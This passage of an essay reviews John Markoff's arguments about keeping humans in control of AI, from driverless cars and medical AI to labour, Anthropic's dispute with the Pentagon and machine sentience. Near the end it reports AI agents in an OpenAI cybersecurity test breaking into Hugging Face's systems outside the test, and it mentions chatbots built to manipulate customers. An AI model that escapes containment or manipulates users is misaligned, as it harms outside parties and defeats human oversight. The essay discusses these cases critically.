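Markoff could fairly reply that both sets of figures compare driverless cars with human drivers in general, many of them tired, drunk or looking at a phone. Deciding between Google's design and Toyota's would require comparing driverless cars with human drivers who have a good guardian angel, and neither set of figures does that. If assisted drivers turned out to be about as safe as driverless cars, a designer could keep people driving with little added risk to anyone else.

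If the driverless car stays much safer, though, safety should matter more than keeping a person in control. Steering is mostly a means of getting somewhere, and the passenger still chooses where to go. For some people, the driverless car adds control. The National Federation of the Blind of Texas welcomed Waymo to Houston because it gives blind riders more independence. For them the car is a good example of augmentation, though Markoff classes it as pure AI. The same reasoning works less well for a weapon, because people want a say in the decision to kill however accurate the machine becomes.

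### Who answers for the machine?

Markoff also makes an argument that doesn't depend on safety. When he spoke to Zicari, he borrowed Shneiderman's warning about abdicated responsibility. The warning is reasonable, because when no person makes a decision, everyone involved can blame the machine.

But keeping a human in the loop can make it easier for designers to abdicate responsibility. In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under a tractor-trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Markoff reported that a federal investigation absolved Tesla of blame and implied that the driver had not been paying attention. If Leonard is right that people can't be reliable backups, a designer who relies on the driver as a backup gives them a job that people do badly, and the driver is blamed when it goes wrong. A Waymo has no driver to blame, so when one passes a school bus, the regulator goes to the company.

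Shneiderman is right that somebody has to answer for the system. It doesn't have to be the person nearest to the system, and it shouldn't be someone who had no real chance to change the outcome. A designer who puts a person in the loop must therefore give that person enough time, information and practice to do the job.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

Many arguments for keeping people involved assume that a person and an AI system make better decisions together than either does alone. Autor and Manyika describe two medical studies with differing results on this question.

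In the first, which MIT researchers published in April 2024, radiologists read scans with help from an AI tool called CheXpert. The tool did better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not, on average, improve their performance. (Autor and Manyika say that accuracy declined, a stronger claim than the sentence they quote from the researchers.) The radiologists often overrode the tool's confident predictions and deferred to its uncertain ones. The predictions came with little explanation, so the radiologists had no good way of telling when to trust them.

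The second study, from 2025, covered 2,133 medical cases and compared doctors alone, five leading AI models alone, and the two combined. According to Autor and Manyika, the combination was right on roughly 85% more cases than doctors alone and 15 to 20% more than AI alone. The combination did better because doctors and models made different mistakes, so each could make up for the other's.

The second result is encouraging, but it supports human involvement more than human control. If a doctor and a machine make different mistakes, a hospital could benefit from pooling their answers without giving the doctor the final say. The first study is a warning against assuming that doctors who have the final say will know how to use it.

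Autor and Manyika conclude that designers should build tools that work with experts where full automation isn't yet possible and human expertise is still needed. They don't think collaboration is better in itself, since nobody wants to operate an office elevator by hand, and they think AI may eventually do some diagnostic tasks better on its own. Their argument gives designers a good reason to keep people involved for now, but it weakens as machines improve, so Markoff needs a reason that would still hold then.

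### Who pays for the human?

Even a designer who knows how to keep people in control usually needs an employer willing to pay for it. In Seattle, Bishop asked Markoff about Amazon's Kiva robots, which carried shelves to warehouse workers, who picked out the goods. Markoff said he was sure the economics of the business would "ultimately push people out of the process". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that the outcome is a designer's choice. An Amazon engineer who wanted to keep the pickers could delay their removal, but if Markoff is right about the economics, someone else would eventually remove them.

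Markoff's best reply is that the economics sometimes favours keeping people. He pointed out that a machine could already make a latte about as well as a barista, but said that a Starbucks without people was "just not going to happen", because customers go there for human contact. Designers can look for similar cases, where keeping a person involved also makes business sense. But this approach depends on human contact being profitable, so it doesn't help Amazon's pickers, whom customers never meet.

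His more hopeful example was Momentum Machines, the hamburger start-up with the human concierges. Its founder, Alex Vardakostas, saw his offer to support their education as a social bargain. The company later renamed itself Creator and opened a restaurant in San Francisco in 2018. But the example was a weak answer to commercial pressure. Vardakostas could offer the bargain because he ran the company, and most engineers don't run theirs. The bargain also did nothing for fry cooks elsewhere whom the machine might replace. Markoff seems to have seen that goodwill would not be enough, because he went on to say society should pay for constant retraining and "socialize education basically".

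Where safety is at stake, Markoff relies on governments to regulate. NHTSA can investigate Waymo's school-bus violations and re-examine whether the fix worked, which no individual engineer could force the company to do. But IIHS says the current system for collecting data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for the other companies.

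### A company that refused

Regulation helps less when the government is the customer. Markoff wrote in 2015 that it would be "truly remarkable" for a Silicon Valley company to reject a profitable technology for ethical reasons. The dispute that now best tests this remark began more than ten years later, so the comparison is not his.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that language. Amodei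 refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). In early March Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

This is roughly what Markoff thought would be remarkable, with some qualifications. Anthropic rejected a contract term rather than a technology, and it wanted to keep selling to the military. Its reasons were also partly technical. It said that AI can undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that some uses are beyond what today's technology can do safely and reliably. Still, it risked losing a large customer to keep people involved in decisions to kill. The company's leadership made the decision to refuse, so an Anthropic engineer with the same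 scruples had an employer who shared them.

According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military didn't want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement either, and had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. If both sides meant what they said, they agreed on keeping humans involved but disagreed about who should guarantee it.

The government has a serious case, because voters can remove it but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic itself says operational decisions belong to the military. But a supplier that won't sell its product for one purpose isn't making those decisions, and the government can look for another supplier. Hegseth went further than looking for another supplier, because the designation also covers contractors who use Claude in the department's systems.

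Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems, by its staff or contractors, was a national-security risk.

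On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with a federal court's ruling in California on a parallel designation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the September ruling stands, a company can still refuse to help build a weapon that kills without human approval, but the government may respond by treating the company as a security risk.

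## How has his position changed since 2015, and which of its assumptions still hold?

Markoff worries less about mass unemployment than he did when he began reporting on automation, and more about what chatbots do to the people who talk to them. He still says that designers choose whether to keep people in control of machines, but he now names others who make that choice too. Advances in AI have made two of his 2015 forecasts out of date, or at least the evidence he gave for them.

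### The robots that come just in time

Markoff became alarmed in 2010, when he started reporting on software that did reading previously done by paralegals and attorneys. He told Bishop that he had his "hair on fire for a long time" about a coming "jobpocalypse". His view was then close to that of Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who thought machines might be able to do everything people do by 2045.

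Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, changed Markoff's mind. When Markoff said robots would disrupt Chinese society, Kahneman replied that the one-child policy would shrink China's workforce, so the robots would come "just in time". Markoff then saw the same trend elsewhere. He said that Japan would lose a third of its population over 30 or 40 years, and that Europe was spending a billion euros to develop a robot that could care for old people.

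This change was well under way when *Machines of Loving Grace* came out. In an interview with Whitman College that autumn, he said he had "really changed" his view, and more so since finishing the book. He had also lost patience with forecasters, and after reading widely in the economics he concluded that "nobody has a clue". He pointed out that the economist Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995, at the start of a decade of strong American growth, and he made fun of a website that gave manicurists a 98% chance of being automated.

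Kahneman's point is a good one about totals, but a labour shortage in Guangdong doesn't give a 50-year-old paralegal in Ohio an income. The larger difficulty is that an ageing country needs machines that can lift and wash people, and Markoff thought those were far off. At the finals of a DARPA competition in 2015, he watched 24 of the world's best robotics teams attempt eight simple tasks. Most of them failed, after almost two years of work and millions of dollars. He wouldn't have let one of the robots near his grandmother. Fortin, in *Perspectives of an AI Legend*, an undated write-up of a later interview, reports that he was still disappointed with consumer robots other than the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Software has improved much faster at reading and writing, the work whose automation first alarmed him.

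Fortin also quotes a more cautious and more defensible version of Kahneman's remark, in which the Chinese will "be lucky if the robots come just in time".

An ageing population complicates the choice between replacing people and assisting them. A robot that looks after someone when no human carer is available takes nobody's job, so an engineer who refused to build it would not be preserving a role for a human. Designers need to ask who would otherwise do the work, which the 2015 argument does not consider.

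### Second thoughts

Markoff gave his talk *Second Thoughts on Autonomy* on 23 September 2019 at a one-day AI symposium in a Cisco building in San Jose. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, held the symposium and billed him as one of two keynote speakers. The programme lists the talk as "Second Thoughts about Autonomy".

The slides contain names, headings and two quotations. Markoff subtitled the talk "or, how I stopped worrying and learned to love the bots", after the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The names include McCarthy, Engelbart, Duvall and Winograd, along with Tom Gruber, one of the designers of Apple's assistant Siri, and Andy Rubin, who bought robotics companies for Google. The headings "Hair on fire" and "Demography trumps technology" follow, and "Masters servants or partners?" and "Cyborg" come later. The slides are good evidence that ageing still mattered to him in 2019,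 but little evidence of what his second thoughts about autonomy were, because they list topics without any argument.

### More people make the choice

By May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, Markoff was saying his book "now seems like ancient history". He told Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic* that whether to keep people in or leave them out was still a design question, but the outcome was "completely up in the air". He gave the example of a call centre, where a company can use AI to make its operators smarter or to get rid of them.

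Fortin's account of the same example goes further. In it, engineers, shareholders, chief executives, designers and consumers share the decision, and profit margins may settle it whatever the engineers intend. This is closer to how companies work than Markoff's 2016 claim that the designers would decide, but it could weaken his argument, because an engineer who shares a decision with four other groups can easily go back to feeling like a cog.

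He had also grown more sceptical about what designers achieve by acknowledging their responsibility, which he had once called the most important thing. In 2009 he reported on a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. The AI researchers wanted to know whether they too should pause. They began to worry about their technology's potential but did not pause, and he told the podcast that they wrung their hands "all the way to the bank". They had noticed the choice and discussed it at length, but that doesn't seem to have slowed them down.

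### The essay of May 2024

In *Two computer scientists, two visions*, Markoff softens the division between AI and IA on which he built his 2015 book. He suggests they may be merging into "some strange amalgam of the two". He also grants that augmentation "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary", since one person with better tools can do the work of several. In 2015 he treated this as a paradox about particular technologies, such as legal software, but here he applies it to augmentation in general.

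Markoff thinks language brings the two together. Each generation of computers reached more people than the last, from mainframes for specialists to smartphones for half of humanity, and a machine that understands ordinary speech can reach everyone. Such a machine also comes between people. The philosopher Martin Buber distinguished "I-thou" relationships, in which people meet each other openly, from "I-it" relationships, in which a person deals with an object or treats another person as one. Markoff adds a third, "I-it-thou", for two people who meet through a machine that filters whom they meet and what they read. Companies are now racing to build chatbots that can persuade customers, which he says outright means manipulating them. He therefore suspects that the debate about human extinction is misplaced, and that the real threat is to "what it means to be human".

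Markoff cites Elon Musk's company Neuralink as an example of the wrong response. Musk hopes a brain implant will let people control AI, but Markoff calls it naïve to assume that control through such a connection would run in only one direction.

His own proposals begin with a "bright line" between human and machine. This doesn't contradict his claim that AI and IA are merging, because the line separates people from tools of any kind. To maintain this line, he asks for removable interfaces, so that people decide when and how they use AI and can still manage without it. He adds that people must resist humanizing their AI companions. He also wants a whole generation to learn critical thinking and to treat machines with the scepticism people usually keep for political opponents. He adapts Ronald Reagan's motto for dealing with the Soviet Union, "trust, but verify", to "verify, but never trust",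 because a machine has no moral compass.

The rule is based partly on experience. In 2023 Markoff showed ChatGPT to Philip Taubman, a former Washington bureau chief of the Times, and asked it for Taubman's biography. All four points in its answer were wrong, and one confused Taubman with his brother. Markoff still used chatbots to help him write, but he checked whatever they told him.

In February 2025, Markoff discussed subjects from the early personal computer to large language models in a Core Memory podcast interview, *On Steve Jobs, Drugs, AI, Risk and the Enduring Magic*. The 2024 essay is his last known written statement on how people should live with AI.

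### Who does the verifying?

Of these proposals, only the removable interface is plainly a job for designers. Users have to do the verifying and resist the humanizing, and schools have to teach critical thinking. Without saying so, Markoff is moving part of the duty away from the people who build the machines.

Some of the responsibility ought to move back to designers. People humanize machines very readily, and designers can encourage or discourage the habit. In 2015 Markoff described XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million users in China, which drew its replies from questions and answers that Microsoft had collected from Chinese social media. A quarter of its users had typed "I love you" to it, which unsettled even its designers. Uenuma (2026), in *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*, quotes Joseph Weizenbaum's conclusion that programs like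 Eliza, the simple chatbot he wrote in the 1960s, could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". If Eliza could do that, it is a lot to expect users of a modern chatbot to resist. The company that gives the chatbot a name, a warm voice and a memory for birthdays is in a better position to discourage the habit.

Verification has a similar problem. People who check a machine that is nearly always right may stop paying attention, like the Google employees who fell asleep in their self-driving cars. People also often ask a chatbot a question because they couldn't judge the answer themselves. Designers can make checking easier, for example by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. If they don't, "verify, but never trust" becomes a way to blame customers for the machine's mistakes.

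The essay weakens Markoff's original 2015 thesis, because engineers can no longer meet their responsibility by choosing intelligence augmentation (IA) over AI. It also leaves him with a more useful one, that designers' routine choices strongly affect whether people can remove an interface, check an answer or tell that they are talking to a machine.

### Machines that design machines

Markoff's remark that machines would not design themselves "in our lifetime" still works as a reply to people who think technology evolves by itself, because companies pay for AI systems and decide to release them. But eleven years later, it looks doubtful as a forecast.

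AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested.

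Machines do much of the work of designing machines. People still set the aims, provide the computers and approve the release, which may be enough for Markoff's argument to hold for now. The head of an architecture firm is likewise responsible for its buildings without having drawn every staircase. But the comparison works only if people can review what they approve, and approval becomes a formality if AI produces designs faster than anyone can review them.

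The laboratories also face Markoff's question about their own staff, since they can use AI to help their researchers or to replace them. The people deciding whether to leave humans out are now deciding about their own work too. Price and performance favor replacement, as they did in the law firms.

### Aware or merely capable?

When Bishop asked whether machines would be sentient and self-aware by 2045, Markoff answered "Absolutely zero". He said AI researchers had overpromised since 1956, when the field's founders thought of it as a summer project. Computers were beginning to see, speak and listen, he said, but "they are not beginning to think". He added that researchers at the Allen Institute had just shown him how badly their software for taking school tests recognised the arrows in diagrams.

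All of this evidence is about capability, and it is out of date. A time horizon of 27 hours doesn't settle whether a system is aware, meaning whether it experiences anything. Chatbots' statements about themselves settle little either. Chatbots learned to write from people who do have experiences, so they would probably talk about feelings whether or not they had any. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer discussed on the podcast, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient because it gave such a nuanced answer when he asked. In 2023, Markoff's position was that systems now appear conscious and self-aware "even if they aren't".

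He may turn out to be right, and the forecast period has 19 years left. But there is no agreed theory of which physical systems have experiences, so a forecast of "unlikely" would have been easier to justify than one of exactly zero.

He was also wrong to treat the doubt about thinking machines as a reason not to worry about dangerous ones. Asked about existential threats in 2015, he gave what he called his "glib answer", that he would pick genetic engineering over AI because new tools were making it easy to edit the DNA that people pass on to their children. To do great harm, a machine needs to be capable, have room to act, and pursue something that people don't want, but it doesn't need to be aware. Markoff saw part of this, because in the same conversation he separated self-aware machines from autonomous ones and said society was not thinking about the consequences of handing decisions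 to software.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in was far less serious than human extinction, but it required capability and autonomy, the two things that have grown most since 2015. Its effect on Hugging Face didn't depend on whether the agents were aware of anything.

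### What nobody intended

Markoff ended the Seattle conversation by saying that a hammer with a couple of billion transistors is still a hammer, with the qualities that people put into it. This was his reason for optimism, but it fits today's AI poorly because engineers don't put most of a model's qualities in by hand. They choose the data, the goal and the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a podcast episode with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, asked what accountability means for systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted".

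Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who spoke on the same Emerson Collective episode as Markoff, gave an example of how engineers can neglect a minority without deciding to. Students learn a standard formula that judges a model by how many of its predictions are correct. But if 95 of every 100 people in the data belong to one group, a model can be wrong about everyone else and still score 95%. This is very close to what Markoff meant by leaving people out "unknowingly", though an engineer who has heard the example can't plead ignorance the next time.

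California is making a version of this argument in court. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether that is true. If foreseeability is the right test, showing that nobody intended the harm doesn't help a company much.

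Much then depends on what the company had to foresee. Perhaps nobody could have predicted which systems the agents would enter or how, but it is much easier to predict that agents built to be good at hacking might hack something outside the test. Wiener's point about independence applies here, because people decided how much independence to give the agents and how well to contain them. Designers can fairly be held responsible for those decisions even when the machine does something they didn't expect. The standard should be what a careful designer would have foreseen. If it were only what the designers actually foresaw, they could best protect themselves in court by never looking for risks. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", so it will struggle to claim that it couldn't have foreseen another one.

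Markoff was already moving in this direction in 2023, when he complained that the software industry had won an exemption from liability early on and that society had never revisited it. "Who's to blame if these systems go off the rail?" he asked. California holds the company responsible, which is sensible for compensation but doesn't establish what any particular engineer should have done.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which is closer to an instruction for engineers. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Markoff was looking for this kind of commitment in 2015, because Microsoft accepts in advance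 that keeping people in control will sometimes reduce performance. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. Even if the training works, the code protects only human control, which doesn't help a worker who has lost their job to a Microsoft model that somebody else can switch off.
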